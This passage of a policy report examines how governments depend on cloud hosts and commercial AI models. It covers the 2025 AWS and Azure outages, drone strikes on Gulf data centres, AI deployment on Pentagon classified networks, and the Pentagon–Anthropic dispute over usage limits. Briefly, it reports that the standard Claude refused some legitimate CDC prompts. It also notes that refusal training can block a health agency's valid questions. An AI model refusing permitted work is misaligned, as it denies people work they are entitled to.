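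Late on 19 October, one Enactor became unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main entry, another Enactor had installed a much newer plan. The slow Enactor overwrote that plan with its old one. The other Enactor, which was deleting outdated plans, then deleted the old plan even though it was back in use. This left the entry blank, and engineers had to repair it by hand because the software could not. The failure was possible only because more than one Enactor was running, which was itself a safeguard against a different kind of failure.

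| Pacific time, 19–20 October | What failed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | New connections to DynamoDB | Blank directory entry |
| 11:48 p.m. to 1:50 p.m. | Starting new virtual machines | Lost contact with servers, then a backlog of network settings |
| 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | Some connections through load balancers, which share traffic among machines | Health checks that removed working machines |

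Engineers restored the directory entry in under three hours, but by then other systems had failed. The software that manages AWS's physical servers has to check in with each one every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB. When DynamoDB came back, this software tried to reconnect to so many servers at once that the attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so its engineers tried fixes cautiously and did not clear the queue until 5:28 a.m.

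New machines could then start, but many had no working network connection because their settings were stuck in another backlog. Health checks treated these machines as faulty and sometimes removed healthy capacity too. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removal.

Virtual machines that were already running stayed up throughout, so customers with a running backup were much safer than those that planned to start one in an emergency. Keeping a backup of a large AI model running means paying for scarce chips that sit idle most of the time.

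Some problems spread beyond Virginia. Customers using certain login methods couldn't sign in to AWS's management website from other regions. Amazon's support site moved to another region as planned, but a faulty account check then blocked legitimate customers from opening support cases for almost three hours. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although they fell out of sync with the tables in Virginia.

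The failure also affected public services abroad. *The State as Tenant* (Commuri, 2026), a Cambridge master's student's entry for a risk prize, reports that it took the British tax authority's online portal offline for fifteen hours and disrupted payments at Lloyds Banking Group. The essay wrongly dates the outage to 25 October. Fifteen hours is also roughly the length of the whole AWS incident, so the portal may have been down for less time.

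In an earlier outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region, in July 2024, a problem in one internal component disrupted several services for almost seven hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia* (2024).

### Faults that spread by update

Nine days after the Virginia failure, Microsoft had a worldwide outage of Azure Front Door, which receives internet traffic at more than 200 sites and passes it to customers' applications and many of Microsoft's own services. A series of changes to customer settings had produced data that the software at those sites couldn't handle (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, *Azure Front Door*, 2025).

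Microsoft released such changes in stages and checked for errors after each stage. But this data caused a crash only later, during a clean-up task, so it passed every check and spread around the world. It also replaced the "last known good" copy that Microsoft kept for undoing bad changes. Reloading the settings from scratch took about four and a half hours. The Stack reported that the outage took more than eight hours to fix fully and affected Azure's management portal and access control system.

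Microsoft has since slowed its release of customer settings, which now takes about 45 minutes instead of about 5 to 10. It also gave some of its most critical services a separate version of Front Door that runs on day-old settings. This is a sensible backup because a new mistake is unlikely to be in both versions, though the day-old settings may lack the latest security rules.

In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software, which customers install on their own computers. The update disabled about 8.5 million Windows devices, grounded flights and froze hospital systems, according to Commuri. The failure spread in the same way as a cloud outage, though it was not one. As with SharePoint, agencies that used the faulty software were vulnerable even if they ran their own servers.

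AI services can fail like this too. On 29 September 2026, customers of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in central Sweden had intermittent errors for about six hours, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). The problem was in a supporting service that looks up account settings for each request. An update at a busy time of day had cleared the stored copies of those settings, and lookups rose to about twenty times their normal level. Health checks then kept restarting the overloaded machines, which left fewer running.

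The next day, Microsoft's paused network updates all resumed at about the same time. They overloaded control planes in 33 regions and cut some customers' private connections to their own buildings. Microsoft concluded that there was "nothing that customers could have done" to avoid the disruption. A backup in a second Azure region would have helped little if that region was also among the 33.

### The arithmetic of backup

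Suppose an agency runs an AI service on one cloud and keeps a backup on another, and each is down 0.1 percent of the time, or 8.76 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both would be down at once for one millionth of the time (0.1 percent of 0.1 percent), leaving the agency without service for about 32 seconds a year.

Now suppose that 5 percent of each cloud's 8.76 hours of downtime comes from a cause that disables both. The agency would then lose both clouds at once for about 26 minutes, roughly fifty times as long as if the clouds failed independently. Adding a third cloud with the same weakness would still leave the agency without service for those 26 minutes. Halving each cloud's downtime would only cut the figure to 13 minutes, if the shared portion stayed at 5 percent.

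These inputs are illustrative, and no public data gives the real shared portion. That portion is probably higher for two regions of one company than for two companies, because the regions run the same software. But two companies' clouds can fail together if the agency reaches both through the same login system or contractor's platform. An agency could gain more by finding and removing these shared dependencies than by paying for another backup.

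### Drones in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Kahn reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) that this was believed to be the first deliberate air attack on data centres in a war.

The UAE region had three availability zones, and the strikes disabled two. 404 Media reported that the fire department shut off the mains power and the generators at one site while it fought the fire. Fire suppression also caused water damage. The zones had separate power and cooling, but they were all within range of the same weapons.

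Several large banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem had outages. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reported that AWS's services for government bodies were also affected. EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren't coming back online soon* reported that in the first days, Amazon's main storage service got better at accepting new files but still couldn't reliably retrieve files already stored there.

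AWS told customers to restore their systems in other regions from remote backups. At the end of April it still expected repairs to take months and had stopped billing for the affected regions. By then, Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, a second Bahrain zone had gone down, which took the whole region offline. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also said they had hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but bne IntelliNews could not verify this (*IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*).

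On 15 September AWS announced that customers had permanently lost any data they kept only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* quotes an AWS statement that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. AWS has not published how many customers lost data, or how much.

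Many government agencies, banks and hospitals must by law keep their data inside the country. Christian (2026) argues in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that these customers could not legally move to a working region and had to wait, but names no agency in this position. A rule that keeps data in the country to protect it from foreign governments can also leave every copy exposed to the same attack.

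Iranian media said the strikes were meant to find out how the data centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. The US military uses AWS, including for some of its AI, but no public evidence shows that it used these data centres or that the strikes affected its operations. Pentagon rules normally require cloud companies to store military data in the United States or on military premises, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* calls it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the data centres hosted any military work.

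Military use of a shared data centre can put its civilian customers in more danger. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel hold that a building useful enough to an enemy's military becomes a lawful target as a whole. An attacker would then not have to count damage to the civilian servers inside when judging whether the harm was excessive. The International Committee of the Red Cross disagrees and would count that damage. In practice, an attacker usually can't tell which servers do what, because cloud companies don't publish where each customer's work runs.

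### Estimates of what states stand to lose

Commuri also tries to measure what governments risk by depending on a few clouds. The essay's outage data come from Parametrix, which insures against cloud failures and so benefits if people worry about them. Parametrix put losses from the October 2025 AWS outage at $500 million to $650 million. Commuri divides this by fifteen hours, adds an allowance for indirect effects such as lost productivity, and arrives at about $55 million an hour.

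The essay then estimates American "GDP-at-risk" from major cloud outages at $55 billion in 2025, rising to between $115 billion and $140 billion by 2030. It doesn't show how it derives the annual figure from the hourly one. Parametrix recorded a little over 150 hours of significant outages a year, which would cost about $8 billion at $55 million an hour. Even that is probably too high, because few outages do as much damage as October's.

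Commuri describes the $55 billion as a rough measure of activity that depends on the cloud, not a forecast of losses. But the essay also assumes that a fifth of American GDP depends on the cloud, which would be around $6 trillion, so the $55 billion is not a usable estimate of either losses or dependence. It also covers the economy as a whole and doesn't measure the effects of a state being unable to pay benefits or read its intelligence reports.

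For governments themselves, the essay proposes an index that multiplies three scores between 0 and 1:

exposure = D × C × L

The score is D × C × L, where D is the share of a state's essential functions that run on commercial clouds, C is its largest supplier's share of government cloud use, and L is how hard it would be to leave. The United Kingdom scores 0.65 × 0.55 × 0.75, or 0.27, which counts as "vulnerable" in the essay. Denmark scores 0.38, the highest of six countries, and India 0.06. Multiplying makes sense because a state that can leave easily is in much less danger, even if it relies on one supplier.

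The scores are too rough to support the rankings, though. Commuri describes them as indicative estimates from public procurement data, surveys and government strategies, and gives no calculation for any of them. Lowering each of Denmark's three scores by 0.1 would reduce its total to 0.24, which Commuri calls "manageable", while raising each by 0.1 would put the total at 0.57, in the worst category.

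The index also does not account for where a country's data centres are or what software they share. It rates Saudi Arabia as "resilient", and the essay cites the country's rules on keeping data within its borders as one reason. Commuri submitted the essay on 31 March 2026, a month after drones hit data centres in two nearby states.

The essay makes a stronger case that customers bear most of the cost of these failures. It puts total losses from the CrowdStrike failure at about $5.4 billion, of which insurers covered roughly $800 million. An insurer can't easily spread the risk when one fault produces claims from thousands of customers at once.

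### The hyperscalers' reply

Cloud companies argue that their services fail less often than the alternatives. After the Virginia outage, AWS described its record as "the highest levels of availability" but gave no percentage. A simple calculation partly supports its case. A service that was down for the entire October incident, and at no other time that year, would still have been up 99.83 percent of the time, compared with 99.45 percent for a government data centre that closed for two full days.

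That doesn't show how clouds compare with well-run government systems, and Jarnecki could not determine this either. Even if clouds fail less often, when a hyperscaler fails, agencies that might have covered for one another can all go down together. A ministry that breaks its own system normally stops only its own work.

The companies have a stronger argument in a war, since they can move work to another country. Most AWS customers in the Gulf recovered this way, and Ukraine kept its public services running in part by moving them abroad. A government with a single data centre would have had nowhere to move its work. It could rent space abroad without using a hyperscaler, as RUSI notes Estonia has done with its "data embassy", but it would have to arrange this before an attack.

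### What this means for classified regions

The October outages could not have spread directly to an air-gapped region, which has its own control plane and name lookup. But if that region closely copies the commercial cloud, it could contain the same defect. After the Virginia failure, AWS switched off the faulty directory software worldwide until it could fix the flaw, so it evidently considered other regions at risk too, though it did not mention classified ones.

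Software usually reaches classified regions later than commercial ones. By then, commercial customers will have run into many of the bugs. A bad update also can't spread to an air-gapped region within minutes, but a repair may arrive late too.

Backup is also harder for agencies with secret data. AWS's Gulf customers could choose among dozens of regions, but these agencies can move only to another region approved for secret data, and each company has few of them. That region must also have the right model and enough free AI chips. The four companies under JWCC provide a backup only if the agency has already set up its system with a second one.

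AWS has promised to publish a summary after any failure with "broad and significant customer impact", but an outage or breach on a secret network could go undisclosed.

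## 2024 to 2026: AI models arrive on classified networks

Large commercial models began to reach classified cloud regions in 2024. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to put AI on its secret and top secret networks, but it has not disclosed whose machines most of the models run on.

### From one model to eight agreements

OpenAI's GPT-4 was one of the first AI models on classified networks. Microsoft had to put a separate copy inside its air-gapped top secret cloud, which took 18 months.

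US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Claude reached classified systems through Palantir's software and Amazon's cloud, Sriram reported for Reuters. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Ordinary commercial models can be a poor fit for government. The standard Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that year, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

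Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* called Anthropic the first AI company to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified systems. That can be true even though GPT-4 was put in the top secret cloud, because Microsoft, not OpenAI, put it there.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI for national security missions (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Each was worth up to $200 million. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle 2026) reports that these agreements were for prototypes and that the Pentagon tried to extend them to its classified networks in early 2026. The talks with Anthropic failed over limits on military use, and the Pentagon excluded the company.

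The agreements of 1 May 2026 were with SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, AWS, Oracle and Reflection, an NVIDIA-backed startup. A Pentagon spokesperson said that some of the companies were already under contract and others were still settling the details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Pentagon didn't give prices or say when the models would be available, so the announcement doesn't show that all eight companies had anything running on a classified network.

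### The route onto the network

The court's order of August 2026 gives the most detailed public account of how a model gets onto a classified network. For Claude, the process works like this:

1. Anthropic trains the model and supplies it to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors.
2. The cloud company and the Pentagon test its security and evaluate its behaviour. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare the answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback.
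3. If the results are good enough, the model receives approval for operational use.
4. The model goes into service on the network. Its weights don't change after that, however much people use it.
5. When Anthropic has something better, it supplies a new model, which goes through the same tests and then replaces the old one completely.

This account rests mainly on Anthropic's own evidence, but the government had every reason to contradict it in court and did not.

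Other developers may work differently. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI operates the safety controls itself and keeps its own security-cleared staff "in the loop". If OpenAI works this way on classified networks, the Pentagon depends on OpenAI's staff as well as its model weights.

More developers also mean more testing. If five developers each released a new model every three months, testers would have to do 20 evaluations a year, and they might have to repeat some of the work for each host and classification level. That workload will make it hard to meet the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models.

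### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's most widely used AI service, GenAI.mil, is on its unclassified network. The Pentagon launched the website in December 2025, and more than 3 million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors can use it to access commercial models with data up to IL5. Google's Gemini was the first model available (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

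The second and third suppliers took much longer. OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT was coming to the platform (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). By June it expected to launch in early July (Konkel and Kelley, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*, 2026). ChatGPT appeared on 31 August, together with SpaceX's Grok, nearly seven months after the announcement. For almost nine months, a platform meant to offer several companies' models had only Google's. A first launch should take longer than an update, but this one shows that a new supplier can miss the 30-day target by months.

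GenAI.mil spread quickly. About 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). More than 1.3 million had used GenAI.mil by 1 May 2026 (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*), and almost 1.7 million had by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

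The September figures conflict. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said on 22 September that 1.7 million people had used the platform and about half a million used it almost every day. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than Mazol's all-time total. Mazol may have been repeating the July number, or the weekly figure may count something other than individual people.

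None of these numbers measures how useful the service is. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reports that one official, who pays for Claude at home, said 20 minutes with it could replace four hours of work on government systems. Part of the problem was that GenAI.mil had no API, which would let other programs use its models. The lack of an API frustrates staff, but it also limits lock-in, because the Pentagon can replace a chat window much more easily than a model that hundreds of other programs rely on. Staff had built at least 100,000 agents on the platform by April, and those will be harder to move.

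The Pentagon wants to offer the same choice of models on its secret and top secret networks. In September, Mazol still described this as a plan.

### Many developers, few known hosts

The Pentagon said in May that it was building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock". Counting developers and hosts separately helps test that statement. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, similarly distinguished the model companies from "the infrastructure companies like Microsoft and AWS".

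One cloud company can host models from several developers. In June 2026, Amazon Bedrock gained approval for OpenAI and NVIDIA models at IL4 and IL5, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The table lists the main deployments and agreements, along with what is known about their hosts.

| Developer and model | Host | Network level | Source |
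|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4 | Microsoft | Top secret | Forecast International |
| OpenAI: models under a March 2026 deal | AWS | Classified, exact level not disclosed | Sriram |
| OpenAI: GPT and GPT OSS | AWS | IL4 and IL5 | AWS |
| NVIDIA: Nemotron | AWS | IL4 and IL5 | AWS |
| Anthropic: Claude, which the Pentagon is removing | AWS | Classified, exact level not disclosed | Sriram |
| Google: Gemini on GenAI.mil | Google | IL5 | Vincent |
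| OpenAI: ChatGPT, and SpaceX: Grok, on GenAI.mil | Unclear | IL5 | Vincent |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT, and SpaceX: Grok, on Palantir's Maven | Unclear | Classified, exact level not disclosed | Vincent |
| Google, SpaceX, NVIDIA and Reflection: May 2026 agreements | Not disclosed | IL6 and IL7 | War Department |

Five of the eight companies in the May agreements were included at least partly as developers: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, NVIDIA and Reflection. Reflection had not publicly released a model by July, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to the defence secretary (2026). That left four developers with a known product, still a big improvement on when the Pentagon relied on Claude alone for this work.

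The choice of hosts has expanded much less. The four cloud companies on the list, Microsoft, AWS, Oracle and Google, are the same four that hold JWCC contracts. The May agreements added no new host unless SpaceX, NVIDIA or Reflection plans to run its own machines on classified networks, and no such plan appears in the announcement.

Only AWS and Microsoft are named as hosts of particular models on classified networks. Google probably runs Gemini itself. If SpaceX, NVIDIA and Reflection all chose AWS, a failure there could disrupt models from four of the five developers at once. If they spread their models across Microsoft, Oracle and Google, an AWS failure might disrupt only OpenAI's models, or perhaps none if Microsoft still offers a recent version of them. The public can't tell which case is closer to the truth, though the Pentagon may know.

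Many users also reach these models through one contractor's platform, Palantir's Maven. Harper also reported that more than 100,000 people use Maven. Claude, ChatGPT and Grok have all run on it. An outage at Palantir could cut those users off from every model, even if the hosts were working normally.

Contractors may add to the concentration. In June 2026 AWS launched a secret cloud for companies that do classified work, according to Konkel. A contractor that builds its tools there will usually find it easiest to use the models that AWS offers.

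### How a host chooses its models

Cloud companies often invest in AI developers, which then spend much of the money renting the investors' computers. Amazon and Google have both put billions of dollars into Anthropic, and Microsoft has done the same with OpenAI. When an agency uses the developer's model on the investor's cloud, the investor earns money from the computers and its stake may become more valuable, so it has a reason to promote that model over others. NVIDIA's ties differ because it sells chips to the cloud companies, makes its own models and backs Reflection.

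Such partnerships can also limit where a developer may sell. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had restricted the Pentagon's choice of host for OpenAI's models. Sriram reported that OpenAI changed the agreement after becoming a for-profit company in autumn 2025, so that it could supply national security customers through rival clouds. The deal with AWS followed in March 2026.

AWS accepted OpenAI's models even though Amazon had invested in Anthropic, so investing in one AI developer doesn't necessarily lead a cloud company to exclude that developer's competitors. A cloud company that refuses to host a popular model risks losing the customer's other work too. AWS also had a strong reason to find a replacement after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic.

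The hosts don't appear to publish rules for choosing the models in their classified services. In practice, a host needs a licence from the developer, a customer willing to pay, approval for the network and enough chips. Chips may be the hardest to get. In September, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said of computing power, "We don't have the capacity." He wanted staff to use smaller models where those were adequate.

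A shortage of chips makes it harder to offer a wide choice of models. In a commercial region, a host can often move chips between customers as demand changes, but an air-gapped region has a much smaller pool. If the region could run 40 copies of a large model, a host with one model could use all 40 for it. A host with four models might run ten copies of each, and analysts who all wanted the same one would have to wait while chips for the others sat idle. The host could reassign some of those chips, but it would then have fewer copies of the other models ready as backups if a developer withdrew.

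Open-weight models such as Nemotron and GPT OSS make licensing less of an obstacle, because another host can run them without a new deal with the developer. They still need approval and chips, like any other model.

### What the removal of Claude tested

The Pentagon has already had to replace one developer's model on its classified networks. In March 2026 it gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September, nine days after that period ended, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven had switched months earlier. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that the move is complete.

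This is good evidence that the Pentagon can change AI developers in months, at least when its leaders consider it urgent. Users on Maven could keep the same platform while the model behind it changed. But the move didn't test whether the Pentagon could leave a cloud host. Claude had run on AWS, and OpenAI now also sells its models for classified work through AWS, so some of the replacements may be running in the same data centres.

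Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. But Federal News Network had reported in May that many people in government considered Anthropic's tools superior and that military users were slow to give them up. Users may have come to prefer the newer models over the summer, though Michael also had an obvious reason to call the move a success.

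Even so, Michael had a good argument, independent of the dispute, for using several developers. If the Pentagon had relied on one model and its developer had fallen behind, the military would have been stuck with a worse tool. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that people who can compare several models learn sooner that the systems don't all work the same way.

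The removal may not have reached every part of the department. Breaking Defense noted reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's new Mythos model despite the ban. Anthropic's exclusion was still before the courts in October, when 17 former officials asked for a new hearing (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). The list of eight companies does not appear to have changed by early December.

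### What the contracts contain

Outsiders know little about the terms of these agreements. Biddle's news outlet, The Intercept, sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and received heavily redacted documents. One of them, an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement, included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract but withdrew that confirmation hours later, leaving outsiders little chance of judging what OpenAI agreed to.

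On 6 July, Warren had asked for the full terms of all eight agreements. She asked whether every company had accepted the same language and whether any had received terms that the Pentagon refused to offer Anthropic. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, what limits applied to surveillance and autonomous weapons, and how it tested competing models before choosing one for a task. She requested a reply by 20 July, but none appears to be public.

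Even a complete reply to Warren might not have shown how much the Pentagon depends on the cloud companies that host the models. Her ten questions did not cover whose machines run the models or whether a model could keep running if its host withdrew. The contracts might contain some of this information, but the rest could be in technical plans or separate orders with the cloud companies.

In October a bipartisan group of senators proposed a bill that would have the defence secretary create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

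## 2025 and 2026: who can restrict, change or switch off a deployed model

The Pentagon removed Claude partly because it feared what Anthropic might do to a model that military units were already using. A supplier can interfere with such a model by forbidding a use in the contract, training the model to refuse certain requests, declining to supply the next version, or stopping the current service.

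A contractual ban works only if the supplier learns that the customer has broken it. The supplier can then sue or end the contract, but the model will keep answering. Refusals trained into a model apply on any network, even if the developer isn't monitoring its use. Such training is imprecise, and a model trained to refuse questions about biological weapons may also refuse a health agency's legitimate questions. Withholding the next model does little harm at first, but the customer falls further behind with every release. Stopping the service takes effect immediately, but only someone who controls the machines or the accounts can do it.

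| Power | Who holds it in a public cloud | Who holds it in an air-gapped cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidding a use by contract | Developer, host and contractor, each through its own terms | The same three, though the developer usually can't see how the customer uses the model |
| Training a model to refuse | Developer; the customer can sometimes change refusals by fine-tuning | Developer, but only before delivery; the customer can test the model and reject it |
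| Withholding the next model | Developer, or a host that declines to offer it | Developer, host or contractor; the customer can also choose to keep the old model |
| Stopping a running service | Host; developer, if it runs the service or its licence obliges the host to act; contractor, for its own platform; customer, for its own users | Host, through its cleared staff; contractor, for its own platform; customer; not the developer, unless its staff help to run the service |

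An air gap therefore takes the fourth power away from most developers but not from the host. OpenAI may be an exception because its own cleared staff are involved. The table leaves out governments, which can order any of these companies to act, as the US government did with an export order in June 2026.

### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

In September 2025, Microsoft used the fourth power against Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit. The Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, had reported in August that the unit used Azure to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Most of the data was in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands.

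Microsoft said it had not known what the unit was storing, and brought in an outside law firm to investigate. The investigators worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails, and didn't open the unit's files because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. The records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the unit's use of AI services and storage in the Netherlands.

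On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain accounts belonging to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, along with their storage and AI services. He cited Microsoft's standard terms of service, which forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military kept its other Microsoft services, and the company continued its cybersecurity work for the country.

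By then the unit had probably moved the recordings. The Guardian's sources said it transferred them out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first report, and planned to store them on AWS. The newspaper put the amount at up to 8,000 terabytes. Amazon didn't comment, and no public evidence confirms where the data ended up.

A cloud company can evidently cut off one military unit without affecting the rest of the army. Microsoft was much less able to find out that the unit had broken its terms, and it acted only after journalists with sources inside Israeli intelligence described what the unit was doing. The early warning also helped the unit, because recordings are fairly easy to copy to another cloud. Software built on Microsoft's AI services would have taken longer to replace.

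### Israel's protection against a cut-off

Israel had already tried to prevent this kind of cut-off by its main cloud suppliers. Under Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract worth about $1.2 billion, Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government, including the military. Microsoft bid for the contract and lost.

In October 2025 the same three outlets described the terms of Nimbus, using leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry. The terms reportedly bar Google and Amazon from suspending or restricting Israel's use of their services, even if Israel breaks their usual terms, and impose financial penalties if they do.

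Another reported term covers cases where a foreign court orders a cloud company to hand over a customer's data and forbids it to tell the customer. The company would then alert Israel by paying it a sum based on that country's dialling code. An order from Italy, whose code is 39, would lead to a payment of 3,900 shekels. Google and Amazon denied evading their legal obligations.

| | Microsoft's terms with Unit 8200 | Reported Nimbus terms |
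|---|---|---|
| May the host enforce its rules on use? | Yes | No, according to the leaked documents |
| Can it physically stop the service? | Yes | Yes |
| What would stopping cost it? | Lost business | Lost business, financial penalties and possibly a lawsuit |

A company that makes a promise like this gives up its right to stop the service, but it is still able to do so. Amazon's engineers could still close an account, and Israel would have to claim its penalties afterwards. The promise is still valuable because a company is much less likely to stop a service on principle, or under pressure from its employees, if doing so breaks a contract. If Unit 8200 did move its recordings to AWS under Nimbus, it moved from a supplier that could lawfully cut it off to one that couldn't.

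### "Any lawful use"

The Pentagon wanted a similar promise from its AI suppliers. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were already looser than its commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and attack it without a person making the decision.

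In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought AI had made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address, so "lawful" was too weak a safeguard. His objection on weapons was practical, because he didn't think Claude was reliable enough when a mistake could kill people. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the limits unacceptable.

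The Pentagon argued that Congress, the courts and elected leaders should set the limits on military action, and that a supplier shouldn't add its own. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said Anthropic had proposed at a December 2025 meeting that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. If his account is right, the proposal was unworkable for a military that might have only minutes to respond to an attack. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a court brief supporting the government, made a broader version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He wrote that "operational uncertainty" arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

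The Pentagon grew more suspicious of Anthropic after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026 and press reports said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the raid. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog report that quotes the later appeals court opinion at length, gives this account. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon, before it took any action, that the company did not object to Claude's use in the raid.

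### The deadline and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from sensitive systems on security grounds. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that the government needs it.

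Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

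The formal paperwork followed on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract, writing "I think we are very close here." On 5 or 6 March (the two courts give different dates), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered units to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days and to apply the ban to contractors.

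Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on Pentagon procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | The same first two, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
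| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Ruling for Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | Ruling for the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

### How the hosts kept Claude available

Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which host Anthropic's models, all sell to the military and all offered Claude to their customers. If the ban on "any commercial activity" in Hegseth's post had been applied literally, they would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and Anthropic could have lost most of the machines it ran on.

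Within days of the formal notice, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all announced that customers could keep using Claude for anything other than Pentagon work. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Claude could stay in its office software and its GitHub coding service for customers other than the Pentagon. The three companies had a good legal argument, because the notice covered the Pentagon's own purchases and didn't repeat Hegseth's wider ban. They also had a commercial reason to keep offering Claude, since it was popular and Amazon and Google had invested heavily in Anthropic.

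The government later accepted much of the hosts' reading. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department's position was that contractors could use Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies. The section 3252 designation also allowed them to use it, on a general licence, as a tool to write software for a Pentagon security system, though the Pentagon could forbid that in other ways.

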